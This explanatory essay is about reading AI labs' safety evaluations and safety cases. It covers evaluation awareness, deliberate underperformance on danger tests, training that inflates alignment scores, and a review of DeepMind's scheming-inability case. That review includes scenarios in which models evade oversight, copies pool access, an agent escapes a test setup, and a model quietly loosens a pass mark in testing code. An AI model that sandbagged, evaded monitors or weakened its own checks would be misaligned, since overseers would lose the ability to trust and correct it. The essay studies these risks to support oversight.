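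In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness but objects that it hardly estimates, in its system card, how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. The criticism is fair because the direction isn't obvious. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being watched, which would make it look too safe in the audit, or worse because it thinks nothing is real, which would make it look too dangerous. One way to find out is to make the same scenario more or less realistic and compare the results. Among the limitations of its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that awareness is more common than it believes.

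Deliberate underperformance is a more serious version of the problem. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's results on a danger test with its results on harmless tasks that need similar skills, and with the results of earlier versions. An unexplained shortfall would be suspicious. But a model that held back subtly or consistently might show no shortfall, so finding none is only moderate evidence that the model was trying.

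#### Training that improves the score

Training can also make a test less informative, even when nobody intends to cheat. The clearest evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's own models. The study used three fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

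The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI had resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. Training on responses in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using almost three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, though anyone who saw only that test would conclude that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. In the earlier example, it would raise the share of bad models that pass.

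Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind. It almost never blackmailed people in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic says the only other model it has released after training on this type of data is Haiku 4.5.

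Kutasov and colleagues also found a better method, which was to train the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These look quite unlike the test, where the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size produced the same improvement on the test, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence if the lab trained on something very different from the test.

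Small details of a scenario can also change the result. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A lab that had tried only the name Claude would have measured a lower rate and had no reason to doubt it.

### Questions to ask of a model card

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice from the company's experience of designing, running and reporting evaluations. It deals with propensity evaluations, in which the user may want something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, or may ask an innocent question where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as the right dose of a drug. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

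A reader can go through a model card in the same order, and most of the questions apply to capability tests too. On design:

1. What exactly counts as a failure? Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, asks them to define a pass and a fail and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.
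2. Would a dangerous model have failed this test? The best answer is a result from a model that the lab knew to be dangerous.
3. Did the lab train the model on anything resembling the test?

On how the lab ran it:

4. How many different situations did the lab try, leaving out rewordings? If there were no failures, divide 3 by that number.
5. How many tries did the model get at each task, and did one success count or only success every time?
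6. Which tools did the model have, and how long could it reason?
7. How often did the model recognise the test, and did it then behave differently?

On the report:

8. Which tests are new since the last model, and which are reruns?
9. Does the lab give the uncertainty in its results, and the results that went against its conclusion?

Governments are asking for much the same openness. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. The network is an international group of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, including the EU's AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

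Few cards will answer all nine questions, and some omissions are reasonable, since publishing the details of a weapons test could help an attacker or let the test questions leak into training data. The second question matters most. If the lab gives no evidence about how often its test would miss a dangerous model, a reader can try a range of miss rates. In the example above, increasing the miss rate from 30% to 80% raises the chance that a model with a clean result has the dangerous ability from about 7% to 17%, close to the reader's starting estimate of 20%.

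## Check whether the results still hold between tests

A clean result applies to one version of a model at one time. Labs often keep training a model while testers are still examining it, and they may release a successor within weeks. According to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash was the third release in six weeks from Google's cheaper Flash line.

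### Which version the lab tested

Google DeepMind reports results for the final version of Gemini 3 Pro on its cyber challenges, its manipulation study and RE-Bench. Its full CBRN tests, its misalignment tests and all the outside tests used a similar earlier version, so none of the independent evidence comes from the exact model Google released.

Between full assessments, Google DeepMind runs a lighter check, typically when a round of further training ends. Google's framework now calls this a material capability change assessment. Staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. They look at which model the new version came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may add quick automated danger tests.

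For Gemini 3 Pro, Google found no material change between the versions. As a precaution, Google also ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version to look for signs that the model needed a full re-evaluation, and judged that there were too few to justify one.

This is a sensible shortcut, because nobody can reassemble panels of experts for every version. But general benchmark scores can stay the same while a narrow skill improves. The extra CBRN tests check for that in one area. For situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight), Google expected the final version to perform similarly and reports no extra tests.

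Google has also loosened the rule for when a later version needs a full assessment. In November 2025, meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require one. Since April 2026, Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google therefore has to judge the danger before it runs the tests that would measure it properly.

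A reader should look for a named version or snapshot beside each result. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card doesn't give one, though it specifies whether each result came from Deep Think mode.

### Results taken from a different model

Google also uses lighter checks to apply one model's results to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, bases its safety argument on the February tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google describes as its most generally capable model at the time. Google found no meaningful new capabilities in 3.5 Flash in the areas its framework covers, and concluded that the model was unlikely to reach any CCL. Because earlier models had crossed the cyber alert threshold, Google ran additional cyber tests, which put 3.5 Flash below the cyber CCL.

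Google repeated this argument twice in July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the company again ran additional cyber tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), which covers a smaller model, mentions none.

By July the comparison with 3.1 Pro had become harder to defend. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat it on every benchmark for which Google listed both scores. Scores rose from 12% to 49% on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, and from 42.6% to 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering. Google acknowledged that 3.6 Flash excelled at coding and working as an agent, but still found no material increase in the areas its framework covers. Those areas include machine learning research, and Google doesn't publish how large a gain would count as material.

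Google may have been right about machine learning research. When it fully assessed the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in August, it found that the model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't chain them into a whole research project without help, which put it below the alert threshold in that area. Google's July argument looks weaker for biology, where the August assessment had a different result.

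### How often labs test

Labs have used dates, amounts of computation and planned releases to decide when to test again.

| Lab and period | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, from September 2023 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
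| Anthropic, from February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, with an update when a significantly more capable model comes out |
| OpenAI, from December 2023 | A twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, since version 2 of its framework | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover |
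| Google | A "fixed cadence" of unpublished length, and a significant jump in capability |

Anthropic's early rules used both effective compute and a calendar limit to decide when to retest a model. Effective compute measures progress in training, but a finished model can also become more capable when someone finds a better way to prompt it or gives it better tools. The calendar limit was there so that tests would catch those improvements.

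Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires it to explain how a "significantly more capable" model changes the analysis if it releases one before the next risk report is due. This suits a company that releases models often, but the quality of the update depends on how Anthropic judges which models are significantly more capable.

OpenAI's current rule sets no interval between tests. This is useful because a new release can prompt a test however recently the last one took place. But OpenAI must decide, before it has the full results, whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

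Google's published record doesn't show a regular interval either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the cards it has issued, dates Gemini 3 Pro's card 18 November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 February 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash's 13 August and Gemini 4 Argon's 13 October. Google fully assessed all four models. The gaps between the cards are 93, 175 and 61 days. The tests took place before the cards were published, so the gaps between tests may have been more even. Google may also run scheduled tests that it doesn't publish. A reader can't check from the published record whether Google kept to its cadence.

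### The longest safe interval

Whether an interval is short enough depends on the size of the safety buffer and the speed of progress. The earlier inequality for the next model was

*s* + *e* + *g* < *C*,

where *s* is the last score, *e* the ability that testers failed to bring out, *g* the progress before the next test and *C* the CCL. Suppose that progress consists of a steady gain of *r* points a month for *T* months, plus a sudden jump of *j* points. In the worst case, the last model scored just under the alert threshold *A*. The next one then stays below the CCL only if

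*T* < (*C* − *A* − *e* − *j*) / *r*.

If the CCL is 80, the alert threshold is 60 and testing misses 5 points of ability, then with no jump and progress of 3 points a month, the limit is (80 − 60 − 5)/3, or 5 months. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| Progress doubles to 6 points a month | 2.5 months |
| Testers miss 10 points of ability | 3.3 months |
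| A sudden jump adds 6 points | 3 months |
| Testers miss 20 points of ability | None |

In the last row, a model could score below the alert threshold and already be at the CCL, and no schedule can fix that. If a model scored well below the alert threshold, the lab would have more time. At a score of 50 with the original numbers, it would have just over 8 months.

The interval has to include the time the lab needs to finish the next test and act on the result. If that takes a month, the lab in the original example must start testing by the end of the fourth month. Progress can also speed up after the lab has set its schedule. If the rate doubled from 3 to 6 points a month after two months, the lab would reach its limit after 3.5 months.

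Nobody outside Google can do this calculation for Gemini, because Google hasn't published the alert threshold or the CCL on the RE-Bench scale. The average RE-Bench score rose by 0.23 in the three months between the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, or about 0.08 a month.

Dangerous abilities also improve at different rates. In the manipulation study, Google DeepMind reported no increase in the highest odds ratio, which was 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every risk is tested on the same schedule, the tests have to be frequent enough for the ability that is improving fastest.

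Even a published series of scores may not give the true rate. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hardest single-skill cyber challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google had also given Gemini 3 Pro web search, more tools and more steps per attempt, so some of the increase came from better elicitation, which reduces *e*, and some came from real progress, which counts towards *r*. Google warns that the results aren't strictly comparable. It chose to measure the newest model as accurately as possible, which is right for safety but makes the trend harder to interpret.

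### How fast models improve

The best general estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs only about a sixth as much computation each year to reach the same capability. If nothing else changes, effective compute also grows sixfold a year. The time *t*, in years, that it takes to grow fourfold is the solution of

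6ᵗ = 4,

so *t* = ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years, or about nine months.

A lab that followed Anthropic's old fourfold rule would therefore have to retest after nine months even if its training computation stayed the same. If it also tripled its training computation every year, its effective compute would grow eighteenfold a year, requiring a retest after about six months. OpenAI's original twofold rule would require a retest after less than five months on algorithmic progress alone.

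Anthropic's original buffer was meant to cover a sixfold increase. Testing after a fourfold increase left room for a further 1.5-fold increase while Anthropic finished the tests and responded to them. At a growth rate of sixfold a year, an increase of that size takes less than three months.

A rule that counted only raw training operations would miss these efficiency gains. Effective compute is a better measure, but the lab has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

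Progress could also accelerate if AI begins to do more of the research. In its October report on Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved. If automation spreads, an interval between tests based on last year's rate of progress will be too long.

Averages can hide a jump in a particular skill. Suppose a new model is seven months ahead of trend in one dangerous skill. In the example above, seven months of ordinary progress is 21 points, which is more than the 20-point buffer. A jump of that size would make any testing interval unsafe for a model that started just below the alert threshold. Real progress doesn't come in points, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that one unusual model can exceed a buffer meant for a few months of normal progress.

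Claude Mythos Preview's scores rose strikingly on many tests, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. This supports testing every major model before release, regardless of the testing schedule. It gives less support to the assumption that one model's result below an alert threshold guarantees anything about its successor.

### Google's buffer in cybersecurity

Google has published enough results to show how its buffer worked. The table lists Google's conclusions in the two areas where it eventually could not rule out that a model had reached the CCL.

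| Date of card | Model | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, under an older definition | Alert threshold reached |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | No new result | Below CCL |
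| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | No new result | Below CCL |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out |

In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both crossed the alert threshold in 2025, more than a year before Google's verdict on Argon. In that time, Google switched to harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, ran additional cyber tests on several later models and kept its safeguards in place.

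This is good evidence that an alert threshold can work, but weaker evidence that Google had calibrated the buffer well. Google describes alert thresholds as only marginally earlier than CCLs, and a year is much longer than any gap between its published assessments. The threshold may have been lower than necessary, but that is the safer error because an alert that comes too early mostly leads to extra testing.

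### Google's buffer in biology

The results for CBRN weapons look much worse at first. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in February 2026. Eight months later, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL. If Google ran no full test in between, its models went from below the alert threshold to possibly reaching the CCL between two consecutive tests, which the buffer is supposed to prevent.

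But Google did run one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for the model it released in August, reports that the model reached the CBRN alert threshold but not the CCL. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found a modest improvement over the web. Some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios Google tested.

Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL, because the experts' average scores were modest and some details emerged only when an expert steered the model towards them. The need for steering is a real obstacle for the low- to medium-resourced attackers that the CCL describes. The average is less reassuring, because some experts did get the information from the model, and an attacker needs only one method that works and could learn it from someone else.

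Nothing in the published record contradicts the prediction on Google's February card, which covered models that Google would develop before the next regular test. If the August assessment was that test, no model is known to have reached the CCL before it. By the time of Argon, a model had crossed the alert threshold, so the buffer no longer gave any assurance about the next one. Even in October, Google had not established that Argon was at the CCL, only that it couldn't rule this out.

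This defence depends on whether the August assessment was part of the regular schedule. Google also tests when it detects a large jump in capability, and it doesn't say why it assessed 3.7 Flash in full. If the next regular test after February was Argon's, the February prediction may have been wrong, and only an unscheduled test provided the warning. Google could settle this by publishing the dates of its regular tests.

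The warning also left little time to act, since the cards for 3.7 Flash and Argon are only two months apart. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the new model on 30 September, less than seven weeks after the 3.7 Flash card. Argon was probably well into development by August, so the warning could influence its safeguards and release more easily than its training.

An earlier model may have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, which it had released three weeks earlier based on 3.1 Pro's results. The two Flash models were fairly close in biology. On LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 76.1% and 3.7 Flash scored 82.1%. On the BioMysteryBench problems that humans can solve, they scored 80.6% and 87.1%. Both benchmarks test ordinary research, and a small difference could still separate a model above the threshold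 from one below it. But the scores are a reason to doubt that February's biology result was still a good guide in July. Google had at least strengthened its CBRN safeguards for 3.6 Flash.

Google's descriptions suggest that the ability had been growing for some time. Google described Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN answers as accurate and "occasionally actionable". Three months later, it described 3.1 Pro's as highly accurate and actionable, though still not novel or complete enough to reach the CCL. The verdict was "CCL not reached" both times, so when a lab doesn't publish scores, readers can look for changes in its descriptions.

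Google's buffer gave more than a year of warning for cyberattacks and about two months for biology. Testing every six months would have been often enough for cyberattacks but could easily have missed the biology alert. It would be reasonable for Google to test biology more often than its schedule requires, which its framework already permits when progress makes the buffer inadequate.

### Stealth and situational awareness

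Misalignment results need more care because both the tests and the thresholds may have changed. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the rules, as long as occasional checks don't catch it. In one situational awareness challenge, the model can finish its task only if it notices and changes a setting that limits the length of its answers.

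Argon solved 14 of 15. Both models faced 15 challenges, which suggests that Google used the same suite, but it could have replaced a challenge, improved the model's tools or changed what counts as a solution. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge, and giving Argon a different number would affect its result. The rise from 4 to 14 is therefore a rough sign of progress unless Google confirms that the conditions matched.

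If they did match, the tests in between show two different patterns. Situational awareness improved in steps. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash did even better and could tell when it was in a test environment.

Stealth performance hardly changed over the same period. Google found that 3.1 Pro performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro, and 3.7 Flash similarly to 3.1 Pro. But Argon failed only one challenge in total, so it must have solved at least three of the four stealth challenges. Most of the improvement would have appeared between two cards published two months apart. Argon belongs to a new generation and may have been improving alongside the Flash models, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any one model changed suddenly. Either way, someone relying on the August result would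 have underestimated Argon's stealth abilities.

Google changed the threshold between these results too. In November 2025, a model reached a CCL if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google couldn't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". In April 2026, Google moved almost the same definition to a lower tier, the tracked capability level (TCL). A model at a TCL needs periodic assessments of the remaining risk, and one at a CCL also needs a safety case. If Google now reports that a model has reached no CCL for misalignment, readers can conclude less about its stealth than they could in 2025.

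Google had discounted Gemini 3 Pro's occasional strategic deception because the model was poor at these challenges. It can't easily make that argument for Argon, which solves 14 of 15. The case that Argon is safe from misalignment therefore has to depend more on how the model tends to behave and on whether Google's monitoring would catch misbehavior.

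## Compare the claim with a full safety case

A testing claim fits in a paragraph, while a safety case can be a long document that engineers maintain for as long as a system is in use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Buhl, Sett and colleagues helped bring the idea to frontier labs with *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They think labs should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

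### The parts of a safety case

The charity in the earlier example, whose AI agent can read donors' records and send emails, could write a very small safety case:

| Part | The charity's version |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 2 of the agent, when staff use it to thank donors, won't send anyone's bank details outside the charity before 1 June |
| Sub-claim | The agent can't read bank details |
| Evidence | The database's permission settings, and a failed attempt to read the details with the agent's login |
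| Argument | The agent can't send what it can't read |
| Defeater | A donor may put bank details in an email that the agent does read |
| Answer | A filter removes account numbers before the agent sees the email |
| Residual risk | The filter may miss an unusual format; the director accepts this until 1 June |

The top claim applies to a particular system, use and period, so someone has to review the case again if the charity gives the agent a new tool, lets the public talk to it or keeps it running into July. For a frontier model, the system includes the tools, memory and filters around the model, and the people who check its work.

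The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors skip this part most often, and without it a reader can't tell whether a good test result is relevant to the conclusion.

A real safety case has many sub-claims, and the top claim usually depends on all of them. If there are *n* sub-claims and each has a chance *q* of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as *nq*. With six sub-claims and a 5% doubt about each, that is 30%, or about 26% if the doubts are independent. To keep the total at 5%, the lab would have to reduce the doubt about each sub-claim to less than 1%. If a sub-claim is false, the argument no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow.

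A lab can answer a defeater by finding more evidence, changing the system or making a narrower claim. Some doubts will remain, so someone with the authority to stop the release has to estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

### Google's cyber claim as a safety case

Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL for cyberattacks is useful to rewrite in this form because Google described the tests behind it in some detail. The first row below is the top claim, and the other rows are the sub-claims it depends on.

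| Claim | What Google reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro is below the cyber CCL | Its verdict, with a definition of the CCL in words | The tools, users and period that the claim covers; how much harm is severe |
| Google has identified the attacks that matter | A study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years | A reason to expect future attacks to resemble past ones |
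| A model that can't carry out a whole attack gives attackers too little help to reach the CCL | A survey of experts on what each stage of an attack had cost | How much the model reduces those costs, and what reduction would be too much |
| Gemini 3 Pro can't carry out a whole attack | No success on 13 challenges, with 75 attempts at each | Tests with memory between sessions, or with many agents |
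| The tests brought out its full ability | Command line, Python, web search and extra steps per attempt | An estimate of how much ability the tests missed |
| The verdict will hold until the next assessment | Tests at fixed intervals and after a large jump in capability | The length of the interval |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards that Google kept in place | The size of that risk, and who accepted it |

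The safety buffer can't fill the gap about the next assessment, because Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold.

The weakest step is the inference from the model's failed attacks to the conclusion that it gives attackers too little help to matter. Gemini 3 Pro did very well on Google's single-skill challenges, and a criminal group with its own experts might need help with only one stage of an attack. A model that fails at the whole attack could still provide that help. Google's work on the cost of each stage is the right kind of evidence, but Google would have to connect that work to the CCL by showing how much time or money the model saves at each stage and why that is too little to add severe harm.

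Rewriting the claim produced no new evidence. A full safety case for Gemini 3 Pro could rest on the same 13 challenges and be just as wrong about the model as the original verdict. But a reader can now see that the challenges support one of the six sub-claims, and can ask about the other five.

Google may well have some of the missing material internally, and it never presented this verdict as a safety case. People who do write safety cases make similar omissions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise a UK AI Security Institute template meant for arguing that a model lacks cyber abilities. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

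### Google's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

The most closely examined safety case for a Gemini model appeared in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued there that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two steps:

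1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

This spared Google the harder job of showing that the model's aims were good. For the first step, Phuong and colleagues compared the model to an employee. Oversight at work has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to get around it. For the second step, they relied on test tasks that stand in for real scheming.

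Since the model needs both abilities, Google would be wrong only if the tests missed both. Suppose the tests had a 20% chance of missing stealth and a 20% chance of missing situational awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance that they missed both is 4%. But a model that did badly on purpose would probably hide both abilities, and the chance could then be close to 20%.

The guidance that Barrett and colleagues followed discourages either-or arguments, because one of the two claims often gives too little confidence on its own. They recommend that Google show that the model has neither situational awareness nor stealth. They also doubt that a model needs both. A model without situational awareness could learn what it needs from its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to reduce their oversight.

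### How the reviewers worked

Barrett and colleagues' review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of people who write a case to look for evidence that supports it.

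They had little contact with Google, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They couldn't establish whether Google had used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research, although the model card cites it. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, so their verdict is harsher than it would be for a piece of research.

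They also praised it as unusually open about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses, and they commended Google for publishing the tests. They think every frontier lab should disclose its safety cases, and they attribute the gaps they found more to the state of the field than to Google.

### What they found

Phuong and colleagues' top claim was about "AI model X in deployment Y", and they never specified X or Y. The text limits the argument to scheming by a model that Google uses internally, but the top claim doesn't include that limit. It is also unclear whether internal use means use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

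Phuong and colleagues didn't define severe harm either. Google has written elsewhere that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society does, Google has to state what its own case covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The missing definition also weakens one of the reviewers' best arguments. Phuong and colleagues had claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers offer two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes,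 and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold. The losses from the CrowdStrike outage are above it, but Google could reply that an outage doesn't "significantly harm humanity", a phrase it has used to describe severe harm, and nobody can settle that disagreement without a definition.

Both cases show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage within minutes or hours. An AI with access to such a system might therefore need far less stealth than Phuong and colleagues assumed. Both cases were accidents, though, so they don't show that a saboteur would escape notice.

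#### Moderate and weak support

For each set of tests, Barrett and colleagues considered whether results like Google's would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They answered in words because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

On stealth, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human skill on Google's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such skill in real use. They reached the same two conclusions on situational awareness.

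Phuong and colleagues had already named several reasons for the gap. The stealth tasks differed a lot from the code or research sabotage that worried them, they had few human results for comparison, and poor elicitation could have lowered the scores. They also listed ways oversight might fail, such as a model working too fast for people to follow or producing more code than they can check. They thought the case would still hold in the near future, but they didn't estimate the resulting risk or explain why it was acceptable.

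#### The system around the model

Google mainly tested the model by itself. Barrett and colleagues described a wider system of eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, and found that Google's tests covered only one, the language model. The other components can make up for what the model lacks. Instructions and stored notes can give it information about its situation, and software can combine many small actions into a harmful result even if no single action would trigger a monitor.

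Barrett and colleagues also warned about many copies of one model working in the same company. Each copy might have limited access, but together they could reach almost everything a network administrator can. In another scenario, a researcher tests an agent in an environment with a powerful account and an open internet connection, and the agent escapes. The review was about Google, but the Hugging Face incident happened less than three months after it was published. That incident is good evidence that a safety case about a single model working alone leaves out something important.

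In another of their scenarios, a misaligned model that helps write Google's testing software could slightly loosen a pass mark, allowing a more dangerous model to pass months later. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising as models write more of the code. Similar damage could occur without misalignment if staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to check.

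#### How long the case lasts

Phuong and colleagues expected their case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. They didn't tie this period to anything measurable, so nobody could tell whether the case had expired early. This is a serious gap because Google is trying to build some of the abilities that the case says are absent. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers, but the same skills would help it scheme.

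Even so, a rough expiry date is better than none, and Google's testing claims don't include one. Under a four-month limit, the results Google published for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 would have expired in June, but Google was still relying on them in July, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash.

#### Three arguments for the opposite conclusion

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In the one about the tests, they argue that Google couldn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose, that the situational awareness tests were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than one would expect from their number. The reviewers want proof that the model wasn't holding back. No lab can currently provide that proof, but a lab can report how it looked for signs of deliberate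 underperformance.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. Phuong and colleagues compared the model to an employee, but a model can work much faster than a person, and its copies tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. The people who check its work get tired, see too many alerts and come to trust it.

The remaining objection applies to every claim based on testing. Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests alone can't justify releasing a system capable of severe harm. Regulated industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about how a company designs its products, trains its staff and responds to warnings. For example, no test of the model could have revealed that OpenAI would fail to act on the early signs of the Hugging Face incident.

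#### The cost of a review

One round of comments took four person-months of work. Six people working full time could do the same in about three weeks if the work divides neatly, but Google would then need time to reply, and its major releases can be only two months apart.

A review could be quicker if the lab cooperated. The reviewers could see on a first reading that the case was incomplete, and they spent much of the three months reconstructing material that Google hadn't published, such as a description of the system and a list of the ways it could cause harm. With closer contact, they might have sent the case back early and asked for those documents. Barrett and colleagues accept that labs have good reasons to keep some details secret, but suggest that a lab should at least disclose that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

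### Where labs use safety cases now

The February 2025 version of Google's framework already required a safety case before the release of a model that had reached a CCL. A governance body had to find the case adequate for each CCL the model had reached. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote the rule and insert "we believe" before "the model has reached", because Google can act only on its test results.

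The tests determine whether Google has to write a safety case at all, which is a real limitation. If they miss a dangerous ability, the model gets only a short claim based on the test results, and nobody has to write the safety case that might have revealed the mistake.

Google couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or Gemini 4 Argon had reached a CCL. It wrote a safety case for Deep Think, and by the same rule Argon needed one too. Because Google can't argue in such a case that the model lacks the ability, the top claim has to be that its safeguards will work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the measures this argument would depend on, including safety training, runtime safeguards, post-launch monitoring, action against abusive accounts and a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

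Anthropic has borrowed the idea of a safety case but not its full form. Its March 2025 policy required a report that made "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below a threshold. Its August 2026 risk report includes numbered claims and stated limitations, which serve some of the purposes of a safety case.

#### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI is applying safety cases to training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which came out on 28 September 2026, the company argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing well. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

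1. Staff write a safety case that covers the training itself, the isolation of the systems in which the model runs, and live monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

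The guidelines also cover what happens after the run begins. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. The senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and are assessed on this in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

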